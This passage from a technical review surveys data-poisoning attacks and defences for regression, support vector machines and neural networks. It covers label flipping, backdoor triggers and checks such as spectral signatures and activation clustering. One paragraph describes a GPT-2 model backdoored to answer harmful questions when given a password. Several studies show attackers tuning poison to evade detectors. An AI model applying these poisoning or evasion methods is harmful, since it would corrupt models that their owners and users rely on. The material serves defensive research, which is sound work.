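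Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, report the same kind of failure on real data. They poisoned linear regression models that predicted loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliances' energy use. The attacks raised error in general rather than on chosen inputs, and some versions gave up part of the damage to make the poisoned examples less conspicuous. They tried these defences:

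| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Keeps the examples with the smallest errors | Mostly good with little poison, worse with more |
| SEVER | Removes examples with outlying gradients | Mostly good with little poison, worse with more |
| Proda | Fits models to many random groups of examples and keeps the best | Mostly good with little poison, worse with more |
| Huber regression | Gives large errors less weight | Poor on three of the four datasets |
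| DUTI | Finds the examples that most affect error on a small trusted set | Good, except on house prices |

When the attacker prioritised avoiding detection, most of the defences the researchers first tested (TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression) left the model with a larger error than using no defence. Some defences failed even against attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, once the poison exceeded about 15% of the training set. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the training set, although the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned points.

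Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that enough poison moves the fitted model so far that clean examples have larger errors than poisoned ones, as in the five-point example. Their defence, BayesClean, calculates a range of plausible values for each example and discards the example if it falls outside that range. The range widens when the training data are inconsistent. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when poison exceeded 20–30% of the data, and was competitive with them when there was less. An attacker would rarely control such a large share of an email archive, but might control that much of the data from many identical sensors with the same security flaw.

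Logistic regression can be just as easy to damage. Moreira Costa and colleagues added poisoned examples to eight datasets, again trying to raise error in general. Poison equal to 5% of the training set lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset and 13 on banknotes, but only 1.4 on breast-cancer biopsies. On a dataset of US colleges, poison equal to 15% lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient to nearly 0. This measure uses all four counts of right and wrong answers and is 0 for a classifier no better than chance. Accuracy can hide this drop because 73% of the colleges belong to one class. The study tested no defences, so it doesn't show whether the coefficients would reveal the damage.

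### A trigger among the coefficients

A backdoor should be easier to see in the coefficients than a general attack, because a small trigger has to outweigh everything else in the input. If the rest of the image favours the right class by 5 points and the trigger is four pixels with a maximum brightness of 1, the coefficients of those pixels must add up to more than 5. The evidence for a handwritten digit is normally spread over many pixels.

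Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, tested this on images of digits using softmax regression, a form of logistic regression for more than two classes. The model has a coefficient for each combination of pixel and class. They put a tiny cross in the corner of 10% of the training images that didn't show a 0, and relabelled those images as 0. The tampered model's test accuracy was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% for a clean model. Adding the cross made the tampered model predict 0 for 79.8% of the images that both models otherwise classified correctly. In a closely related linear regression model, the coefficients linking the corner pixels to the class 0 were visibly abnormal.

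Granziol and Flynn also compared two kinds of curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Curvature with respect to the coefficients hardly changed after poisoning. In linear regression it equals XᵀX, which doesn't include the labels, and a small mark on a few images barely alters the features. Curvature with respect to the input pixels increased much more, and its strongest direction, drawn as an image, clearly showed the cross. Subtracting the part of that direction that showed the cross from incoming images largely disabled the backdoor, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

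For linear regression with one output, the second kind of curvature is bbᵀ, the coefficients multiplied by each other, so a person could learn everything in it by reading the coefficients. It is more useful for models whose coefficients are harder to read. Granziol and Flynn also prove that, for random data, the coefficients line up with the trigger, and more strongly as the share of poisoned examples grows. Their formula seems to overstate the strength of this effect by a factor of two, because it implies an output near 2 for a very strong trigger that the training data labels as 1. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on that factor.

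The digit test was easy because the corners of these images are almost always blank, so a clean model should give those pixels almost no weight. A trigger made of pixels that digits normally use, or spread faintly over many pixels, would probably be harder to detect. Granziol and Flynn considered only triggers that add the same pattern to every poisoned example, and they didn't measure how often someone without a clean model for comparison would spot one.

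The signal also weakened in larger models. In a deep network trained on small photographs, reducing the share of poisoned images made the signal disappear well before the trigger stopped working. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to answer harmful questions when given a password, and ranked its tokens (words and word fragments) by their weight in the strongest direction of curvature. The parts of the password rose from below 30,000th to between 57th and 97th. Someone who already knew the password would notice this rise, but anyone else would have to pick the parts out from dozens of ordinary tokens that ranked higher.

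## Do support vectors give poisoned examples away?

Training a support vector machine gives every training example a weight, and the support vectors are those with nonzero weights. A defender can start looking for poisoned examples among them, but clean examples near the decision boundary are support vectors too, and the poison also changes their weights.

### How the machine weighs its examples

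A linear support vector machine gives each input x a score, f(x) = w · x + b, and the sign of the score decides the class. With labels y of +1 and −1, training finds the w and b that minimize

½‖w‖² + C × Σξᵢ, where ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

The gap between the classes runs from a score of −1 to a score of +1, and a smaller w makes it wider. The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of its class's edge of the gap. If the slack is above 1, the machine misclassifies the example. The owner chooses C, the weight of the penalty on slack. This version is called "soft-margin" because it allows some slack.

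The best w is a weighted sum of the training examples:

w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σαᵢyᵢ = 0

The weight αᵢ depends on the example's position. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses these names:

| Weight | Name | Position |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | Reserve point | On the correct side, at or beyond the edge of the gap |
| 0 < α < C | Margin support vector | Exactly on the edge |
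| α = C | Error support vector | On the edge, inside the gap or on the wrong side |

Every training example that the machine misclassifies has the maximum weight, C. If a machine trained on 1,000 clean examples misclassifies 10% of them, at least 100 clean examples have this weight.

The condition Σαᵢyᵢ = 0 means the two classes must have equal total weight. If a poisoned example labelled negative gets a large weight, the positive examples, most of them clean, need more weight to balance it.

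### What the cap limits

In a linear support vector machine, one example contributes at most C × ‖x‖ to w. C limits the example's weight but not its distance from the rest of the data, so an extreme example can still have a large effect.

Machines with curved boundaries replace the products of inputs with a kernel, k, which measures how similar two inputs are. The score becomes Σαᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b. A common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. This kernel is never above 1, so one example's term can't change a score by more than C, however extreme the example. But adding an example also changes b and the other weights, and the terms of many poisoned examples add up.

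The cap also sets a minimum number of poisoned examples for a backdoor in a linear machine. The four-pixel trigger from the previous section had to outweigh 5 points of evidence. If those pixels are blank in every unpoisoned training image, each trigger pixel's coefficient is the sum of the poisoned images' weights. Four times that sum must exceed 5, so the sum must exceed 1.25. The attacker therefore needs at least two poisoned images with C = 1, and at least 126 with C = 0.01. A defender who notices a strange coefficient can use the same sum to find the examples responsible for it.

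### One poisoned example among five

Suppose the inputs are points on a line and C is 1. The honest examples are negatives at −2 and −1 and positives at 1 and 2. The solution is w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at 0. An attacker then adds a point at 3 with the label "negative". The solution moves to w = 2/3 and b = −1/3, and the boundary moves to 0.5:

| Position | Label | Weight before | Weight after | Slack after |
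|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Negative | 1/2 | 8/9 | 0 |
| 1 | Positive | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Positive | 0 | 8/9 | 0 |
| 3 (poison) | Negative | – | 1 | 8/3 |

Accuracy on the four honest points stays at 100%. Only new inputs between 0 and 0.5 change class. The poisoned point and the honest point at 1 both have weights at the cap, so the weights alone don't identify the poison.

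The defender might instead rank examples by their terms in the sum for w, but this ranking depends on where the origin is. The poison's term is −3, while the others lie between 0 and 1.8. Moving every point 3 units to the left leaves w unchanged but makes the poison's term 0.

Slack works better here, because the poison has four times as much slack as the honest point at 1. Slack fails if the attacker puts the poison at 10 instead of 3. The best solution is then w = 0 and b = −1, so the machine classifies everything as negative. The poison has zero slack and a weight of about 0.5, while the two honest positives each have a slack of 2 and a weight of 1, so both measures are highest for the wrong examples. The damage is obvious from the accuracy, but a defender who deleted the examples with the most slack would make it worse. Scaling or limiting the features before training would make such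 an extreme example harder to plant.

### Crafted images and flipped labels

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes how to construct a damaging example. The attacker copies an image from one class, gives it the other class's label, and calculates the small pixel change that would most increase the loss on a separate set of images. After each change, the attacker updates the support vector machine's solution and repeats the calculation. If the image's weight falls to zero, the attack can't make further progress.

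The researchers trained linear support vector machines to distinguish two handwritten digits, using 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one crafted image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the wrong label alone caused. The crafting also made the image look more like the digit it was falsely labelled as. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter. Such changes probably make the poison harder to detect by measuring its distance from honest examples with the same label. The attacker had to know the training data and control the label, which someone sending email to a spam filter often can't do.

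The same attack did little in a later test on digits. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) used 1,500 training images and an RBF kernel, and the error stayed near 1% with up to 30% poisoned data. On simulated radio signals, however, the error rose by 22 percentage points. They suggest that the attack is often weak because it optimizes one example at a time and may find only a mediocre solution.

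An attacker can do a lot of damage by changing only labels. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) looked for the label changes that would most increase error. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they used several approximate methods. On an artificial dataset, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error of a support vector machine with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. On real datasets with 500 training examples, flipping 20% of the labels raised the error to almost 50%, about what guessing would give on balanced classes. When they instead flipped random labels, or those of the examples nearest to or farthest from the boundary, the error hardly reached 30%.

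One of their methods, alfa-tilt, tends to flip the labels of examples that had zero weight, and so were not support vectors, in the SVM trained on clean data. These examples are far enough from the boundary to be classified reliably, and with the wrong label they are likely to become support vectors. A defender who inspected only the clean model's support vectors would therefore miss the examples this attack tends to flip.

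These attacks raised error in general, so they show how much influence poisoned support vectors can have, but not whether a defender could detect targeted damage.

### Why not delete whatever spoils the gap?

A defender who expects z poisoned examples could delete the z examples whose removal leaves the widest gap. In the five-point example, trying each deletion in turn would find the poison. Larger groups have too many combinations to try, and deleting examples one at a time can miss groups of examples that mask each other.

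*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) proves that no fast method can always find the best points to delete unless P = NP. The proof uses a simplified SVM that separates a set of points from the origin by a gap. It starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions. Each variable becomes a pair of points on opposite sides of the origin. No line or plane can have both points on one side and the origin on the other, so the defender must delete one, which amounts to choosing true or false. Each condition becomes another point, which fits beyond the gap only if those choices satisfy it. With l variables, the gap can reach a width of 1/√(l + 1) only if all the conditions can be met. A fast method that always found the best deletions would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

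The theorem also rules out any method that can get as close as desired to the widest gap in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size and the required precision. It leaves open whether a fast method could always get within, say, 1%. The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary datasets may be much easier. Even solving the problem wouldn't guarantee finding the poison, because clean examples near the boundary also narrow the gap.

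### Looking for clusters

Several defences look for examples that don't fit with others that have the same label, without using the machine's weights. Two of them use DBSCAN, a clustering method that counts how many neighbours each example has within a chosen radius. Examples with enough neighbours are core points, and core points within that radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Other examples within the radius of a core point join its cluster, and the rest are outliers.

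Ding and colleagues run DBSCAN on each class separately and keep only the largest cluster in each. They prove that this removes every poisoned example and no honest ones if there are enough honest examples and every poisoned example is far enough from the region where honest examples with its label occur. The number of honest examples needed grows steeply with the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the examples vary and can be much smaller than the number of recorded features.

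They compared this method with others, including a filter called Loss, which removes the examples that a trained model fits worst. For a support vector machine, this is close to testing each example's slack. The table gives F1 scores for finding poisoned examples at poisoning rates between 4% and 10%. The two attacks were a label-flip attack that Xiao and colleagues describe and one called min-max, which adds new examples.

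| Dataset | Attack | DBSCAN | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Label flips | 1.00 | Below 0.1 to 0.70 |
| Letters | Min-max | 1.00 | Below 0.1 to 0.19 |
| Mushrooms | Label flips | 0.72–0.86 | Below 0.1 to 0.60 |
| Mushrooms | Min-max | 0.72–0.87 | Below 0.1 to 0.37 |
| Satellite images | Label flips | 1.00 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Satellite images | Min-max | 0.95–0.98 | 0.34–0.52 |

These are some of the best results for finding individual poisoned examples, and they suggest that slack is a poor way to identify them. However, Ding and colleagues adjusted the DBSCAN radius until the number of discarded examples matched the number of poisoned ones, a number that a real defender wouldn't know. At an F1 of 0.72, about 28% of the discarded examples were clean and about 28% of the poisoned ones remained. The label flips on satellite images were also easy to find, since a filter that only removes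 examples far from the centre of their class scored at least 0.98.

The other method, *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016), first clusters the examples without using their labels. It then adds the label as an extra coordinate, multiplied by a large number, and measures each example's average squared distance from the others in its cluster. A 0 labelled as a 1 looks like other 0s, so it ends up in their cluster, but the extra coordinate puts it far from them. Curie discards examples whose distance is unusually large.

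Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on 2,500 images of zeros and ones, using the crafted-image attack. With 5% of the data poisoned, Curie raised a linear support vector machine's accuracy from 85.1% to 99.0%, close to the 99.2% on clean data. It also reduced the classifier's false-positive rate from 22.1% to 1.9%. They tested on held-out parts of the same data and don't say whether they removed the poisoned images from those parts. If they didn't, the wrong labels could explain up to about 5 points of the 14-point loss of accuracy without Curie. They also don't report how many clean images Curie discarded.

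The multiplier for the label matters too. With 2% poison, accuracy was at least 99.0% for multipliers from 100 to 5,000, but at 1 and at 10,000 it was lower than with no filter.

Curie helped much less when Weerasinghe and colleagues tried it against the same attack on six datasets. Averaged over poisoning rates from 0% to 30%, it lowered the error by at most 1.4 points and slightly raised it on two datasets. The attack was weak on some of these datasets, which left little to repair, but that doesn't explain why Curie didn't help on the radio data.

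### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Weerasinghe and colleagues propose reducing the influence of suspicious examples instead of discarding them. They use local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an example. If F(r) is the probability that another example lies within distance r, then

LID(r) = r × F′(r) / F(r)

Here F′ is the rate at which F grows, and the LID at the example itself is the limit as r shrinks to zero. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling r doubles the number of neighbours, and the LID is 1. On a flat surface, it quadruples the number, and the LID is 2. With distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

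LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) × Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

An example with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an estimated LID of 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is 12.5. An example that sits apart from a group typically shows the second pattern, because its nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

An example with a flipped label tends to be far from other examples with its new label and close to examples with its original label. The researchers therefore divide its LID among examples with the same label by its LID among examples with the other label. Their version, K-LID, replaces ordinary distance with one based on the RBF kernel, which separates the classes better. They convert the result into a number β between 0.1 and 1, and cap example i's weight at C × βᵢ instead of the usual C. The most suspicious examples can therefore have at most a tenth of the usual maximum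 weight.

Against alfa-tilt, with flip rates from 0% to 30%, K-LID lowered the average error on digits from 17.1% to 6.6%. On the other five datasets it lowered the error by 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 27% and 41%. A least-squares version of the support vector machine, which spreads weight over all the examples without singling out suspicious ones, had an error of 23% on the radio data, against 38% for K-LID.

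To convert K-LID values into β, the defender needs to know how they are distributed among honest and poisoned examples. The researchers seem to have learned this from the attacked data, using their knowledge of which labels they had flipped. Even with this knowledge, the distributions overlapped heavily at a flip rate of 30%. The researchers suggest that a real defender could simulate an attack or ask an expert to check some of the data.

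### A comparison from 2025

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested Curie and K-LID on three datasets. They attacked images of the digits 1 and 7 by flipping labels among the examples with the largest α. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, they flipped the labels of points far from the boundary. On film reviews, they flipped the labels that most affected a language model. All the machines used an RBF kernel, and these are their accuracies at the end of training:

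| Data and share of labels flipped | No defence | Curie | K-LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Digits, 10% | 92.0% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Digits, 25% | 74.1% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| Crescents, 5% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 96.4% |
| Crescents, 10% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Crescents, 25% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Film reviews, 40% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.9% |

Curie raised accuracy considerably on digits but lowered it on the crescents at 5% and 25% poisoning, even though Bal and colleagues had set its threshold using the true poisoning rate. K-LID raised accuracy on digits at 10%, lowered it on both digits and the crescents at 25%, and made little difference otherwise. These accuracies don't show how many poisoned examples either method found.

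Bal and colleagues' own defence, FLORAL, uses the weights directly. In each round of training, it lists the examples with the largest α, flips the labels of a random selection of them and adjusts the machine, so that the boundary depends less on any one label. With 25% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 83.0% on digits and 76.8% on the crescents, better than Curie or K-LID. On the crescents, its flips reversed 25–35% of the poisoned labels. But FLORAL deliberately flips clean labels as well, so a defender can't use the examples it flips as a list of poisoned ones.

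## Do a training example's neighbours show that it was poisoned?

A poisoned example with a false label often sits among examples with a different label. Neighbourhood checks look for this mismatch.

For each training example, the basic check finds the k nearest others in the chosen feature space and calculates the neighbour disagreement:

dᵢ = (number of the k neighbours whose label differs from example i's label) / k

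The defender flags every example that scores above a threshold, such as one half, and then deletes it, relabels it or has someone read it. Suppose k is 5, and the nearest neighbours of an email labelled "legitimate" are four spam emails and one legitimate one. The email scores 0.8, so the defender flags it. Clean emails near the boundary between the classes can also score high, causing false alarms.

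*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) used a version that repairs labels by giving each example the most common label among its neighbours, if enough of them share it. In its tests, an attacker flipped 20 of 100 training labels to do as much general damage to a linear classifier as possible. This multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast-cancer biopsies, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. With relabelling, the error was close to its original level on all three datasets. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

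This was a fairly easy test, because attackers who want to do the most damage tend to flip labels far from the boundary, where all the neighbours have the right label. Paudice and colleagues also chose k using 100 trusted examples, and they left the problem of poisoned examples that work together for future research.

### Poisoned examples that mask each other

Suppose an attacker sends six almost identical spam emails and gets them all labelled "legitimate". With k = 5, each email's nearest neighbours are the other five, which have the same false label, so all six score zero, lower than many clean emails.

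A larger k reaches past the group. If m poisoned examples sit close together among clean examples of another class, each has m − 1 poisoned neighbours, and its score is (k − m + 1) / k, or zero if k is smaller than m. For six poisoned emails:

| k | Poisoned neighbours | Clean neighbours | Neighbour disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.55 |
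| 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |

The score exceeds one half only when k is greater than 2(m − 1). The defender doesn't know m and could choose a very large k, but that would also flag small, unusual groups of honest examples. For instance, six genuine emails from a pharmacy, surrounded by spam about medicines, would get exactly the same scores as the poisoned ones.

Beta Poisoning, an attack on classifiers with two classes, produces tight groups of this kind. It blends several real examples of one class and gives the result the other class's label. Because the blends all lie near the middle of the first class, they also lie near each other. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a warning sign and tested four checks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs:

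| What the check flags | Precision and recall, digits | Precision and recall, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples unusually close to their neighbours | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Examples close to the other class's average | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| The cluster of examples closest to the other class's average | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |
| Examples whose nearest neighbours and wider neighbourhood have different majority labels | 55%, 100% | 62%, 98% |

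Local intrinsic dimensionality, covered in the previous section, picks out examples that sit apart from the others. The first check here looks for the opposite, so a defender who doesn't know the attack would have to look for both.

The perfect scores also depend on a well-chosen threshold. Gulciftci and Gursoy picked the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. For the first check, distances between 3 and 5 worked, but at distances below 3, precision and recall both dropped considerably. The poisoning rate was 20%, and they didn't test an attacker who spreads the poisoned examples out. Spreading them out would make them harder to detect with the first check, though it might put clean neighbours between them and raise their neighbour disagreement.

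### Whose features?

Raw pixels make poor features, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) also points out that neighbour checks work less well when there are many features. Distances to near and far examples then become similar.

A neural network can supply better features. Each layer produces a list of numbers for an image, and in the last layers these lists are usually close together for images of the same class. But if the network learned from the poisoned labels, it may have learned to place a dog falsely labelled "cat" among the cats, where its neighbours' labels match the false one.

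Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters. They used an attack called FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels, so no training image contains the trigger. FLIP records how a network learns from images that do contain the trigger, then searches for labels that make training on unmarked images follow the same course. After 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels were changed, a network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. Its accuracy on unmarked images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. In a second attack, the network classified 94.7% of marked dog images as cats.

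They ran the same checks on the same labels and changed only the source of the features. One source was DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels. Another was a network trained on the correct labels. A real defender wouldn't have the correct labels, but the comparison shows whether the poison or the type of network is to blame.

Besides neighbour disagreement, they tried a class-average check. It compares an image's similarity to the average of its labelled class with its similarity to the closest other average. A trimmed version first drops the 20% of each class farthest from the average and recalculates, so that false labels distort the averages less. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for the dogs labelled as cats, where guessing would score 0.03:

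| Source of the features | Neighbour disagreement | Trimmed class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, large version | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Neighbour disagreement identified poisoned examples with an AUC of 0.546 using the poisoned network's features, 0.967 using the small DINOv2's features, and 0.995 using the correctly trained network's features. The low score therefore came from fitting the false labels, which removed nearly all the evidence against them from the features, and not from the network's design.

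DINOv2 had an advantage on CIFAR-10, however, because a simple neighbour vote using its features already classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. Dey and Islam warn that it might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images, which they didn't test. They also used only one dataset, one network design and one working trigger.

### Better detection scores and worse models

A defender who doesn't know which labels are false could delete every image whose label differs from those of more than half of its 20 nearest neighbours. With the small DINOv2's features, this rule flagged 2,981 images in the truck attack, including 91.3% of the false labels. In the dog attack, it flagged 2,728 images, including 67.7% of the false labels. In both cases, more than half of the flagged images were clean.

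Dey and Islam then gave several checks the same number of deletions and retrained the network on what was left. One was Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. It compares each label with the predictions of a classifier that didn't see that example in training. These are the results for the dog attack:

| Check | AUC | Area under precision–recall curve | Attack success after retraining |
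|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.42 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.67 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

The two checks with the lowest AUC left by far the safest models. AUC counts all 48,500 clean images equally, but deletion affects only the top of the ranking. Suppose a check ranks 1,000 clean images first, then the 1,500 falsely labelled images, then the remaining clean images. Its AUC is 47,500 / 48,500, or 0.98, but deleting the top 1,000 images would remove none of the falsely labelled ones.

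The area under the precision–recall curve depends more on the top of the ranking, and here it does tend to be higher for the better family of checks. It is less reliable for comparing checks that perform similarly. Neighbour similarity, which measures how similar the neighbours are instead of only counting them, scores better than neighbour disagreement on both measures but left a slightly worse model in both attacks. Differences of two or three points may be chance, though, since attack success with the trimmed check had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs.

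Deletion removed the truck attack, leaving a success rate of 0.2%, but about a quarter of the dog attack survived. Some of that is ordinary error, because a clean network also mistakes 6.1% of the marked dogs for cats. The researchers' explanation is that 265 dogs could be relabelled as cats without more than half of their neighbours disagreeing, while no trucks could be relabelled as deer this way. These counts can be calculated before any attack. About a quarter of the attack also survived in two further cases, with counts of 72 and 82. That fits the explanation, but the researchers trained networks for only one pair of classes with a count of zero.

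### When the attacker knows the check

The checks ranked differently when Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knew the feature space and the scoring rule, and who changed only labels that would score below a chosen limit. In the dog attack, when the attacker was avoiding the class-average check, that check found just 1.4% of the changed labels. Neighbour disagreement, which had done much worse before, found 58.5%.

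Neighbour disagreement is also harder to evade. With 20 neighbours, the score can take only 21 values, so an attacker can't lower it by a tiny amount. An attacker could change 579 labels without exceeding the limit on the class-average check, but only 5 without exceeding the same limit on neighbour disagreement.

After retraining, however, the choice of check made little difference. Each check deleted 5% of the data:

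| Check the attacker avoided | Attack success with neighbour disagreement | Attack success with class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Class averages | 22.2% | 24.2% |

In the bottom row, one check caught 45.0% of the false labels and the other 28.4%, but the difference in attack success could easily be due to chance. Deletion lowered attack success by four or five points with either check. Attack success without any check must therefore have been below 30%, compared with 94.7% for the attacker who ignored the checks. Having to avoid the check hurt the attacker much more than the deletions did. This attacker chose which labels to change but not what to change them to, so one who optimized both might do better.

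### Looking for a separate group

Clustering checks look within each class for a group of examples whose features differ from the rest, instead of comparing labels. The features come from the network trained on the suspect data. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the poisoned training images contain the trigger, and the network has learned to respond to it, which should set those images apart.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe one such check. For each class, it subtracts the class average R̄ from every example's features Rᵢ and finds v, the direction along which the results vary most. The score is

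((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. Suppose a class has 95 clean examples at 0 on a line and 5 poisoned ones at 10. Their average is 0.5, so the clean examples score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to a class of 5,000. In most of their main experiments, ten or fewer poisoned images survived the deletion, and after retraining the trigger worked about as rarely as on a clean network. In the worst case, 57 of 250 survived, but that backdoor had worked on only 74% of marked images before the deletion. A network that relies less on the trigger probably also separates marked images less clearly from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, also notes that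 clean and poisoned images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the check deletes one and a half times that many from every class. With a limit of 250, that is 3,750 images over ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy stayed at 92–93%, so deleting them did little harm here. Researchers still use the method, for example on models that process computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of such a model's training data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

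The other standard check, activation clustering, comes from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It takes each example's features from the network's last hidden layer, reduces them to about ten numbers and splits each class into two clusters using k-means. K-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, so the defender needs a second test. The defender can check whether one cluster is much smaller than the other. A slower test is to retrain the network without one cluster and see how it classifies the removed examples. If it puts most of them in another class, their labels are probably false.

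Chen and colleagues separated clean and poisoned examples almost perfectly on digits, road signs and film reviews by clustering the model's activations. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits gave an accuracy of only 58.6%. In the film reviews, the most common words in the small cluster included the trigger, a made-up signature, as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd words for reviews labelled negative. A person reading that list would have a good chance of spotting the attack.

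### The price of 90%

Dey and Islam calculated how many clean images each check would delete while catching 90% of FLIP's false labels. The checks included SPECTRE, a version of spectral signatures that uses statistics less sensitive to outliers, and a simple filter that deletes the images with the highest training loss.

| Check | Clean images deleted, truck attack | Clean images deleted, dog attack |
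|---|---|---|
| Trimmed class averages, DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never caught 90% |
| Training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

Much of the gap comes from not knowing which class the attacker targeted. SPECTRE and the two older clustering checks deleted the same share of every class. Deleting 20% of each class removes 10,000 images, of which at most 1,500 can have false labels, so at least 8,500 must be clean. Given the target class in the dog attack, SPECTRE caught 83% of the false labels and deleted 1,739 clean images, which is roughly competitive with the class-average check. A real defender also couldn't stop at exactly 90%, because finding that point requires knowing which labels are false.

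DINOv2's features didn't help the clustering checks. Within the target class of the dog attack, activation clustering had an AUC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. DINOv2 never learned the backdoor, so nothing had trained it to separate the falsely labelled images from the others. Features that the labels haven't influenced are therefore best for comparing labels, while the poisoned network's own features are best for finding clusters.

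### False alarms and a missed backdoor

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both clustering checks on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, with five training runs at each poisoning rate. The trigger was a white square in a corner. For activation clustering, Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it contained at most 35% of its class.

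| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target class | AUC of spectral signatures | Poison caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

In the last row, both checks failed although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of marked images. Tamang also combined the checks into one score, which did no better there. The attack had moved 5,000 images into a class of 5,000, so half of the resulting class was poisoned. Clustering probably failed because neither cluster was small enough to flag.

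Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures fail, but the method's formula suggests a reason. It scores each example by its squared distance from the average along the line. If half of the examples are clean and at 0, and half are poisoned and at 10, the average is 5 and every example scores 25, so the scores cannot separate the two groups. The proof by Tran and colleagues also assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned. The gradual fall in AUC as the poisoned share rises fits this explanation.

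Clustering also raised false alarms in two of the five CIFAR-10 runs without poison, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images (3.5% and 3.0%). It flagged none in the other three runs or in any of the five clean X-ray runs. The CIFAR-10 runs differed only in their random seed.

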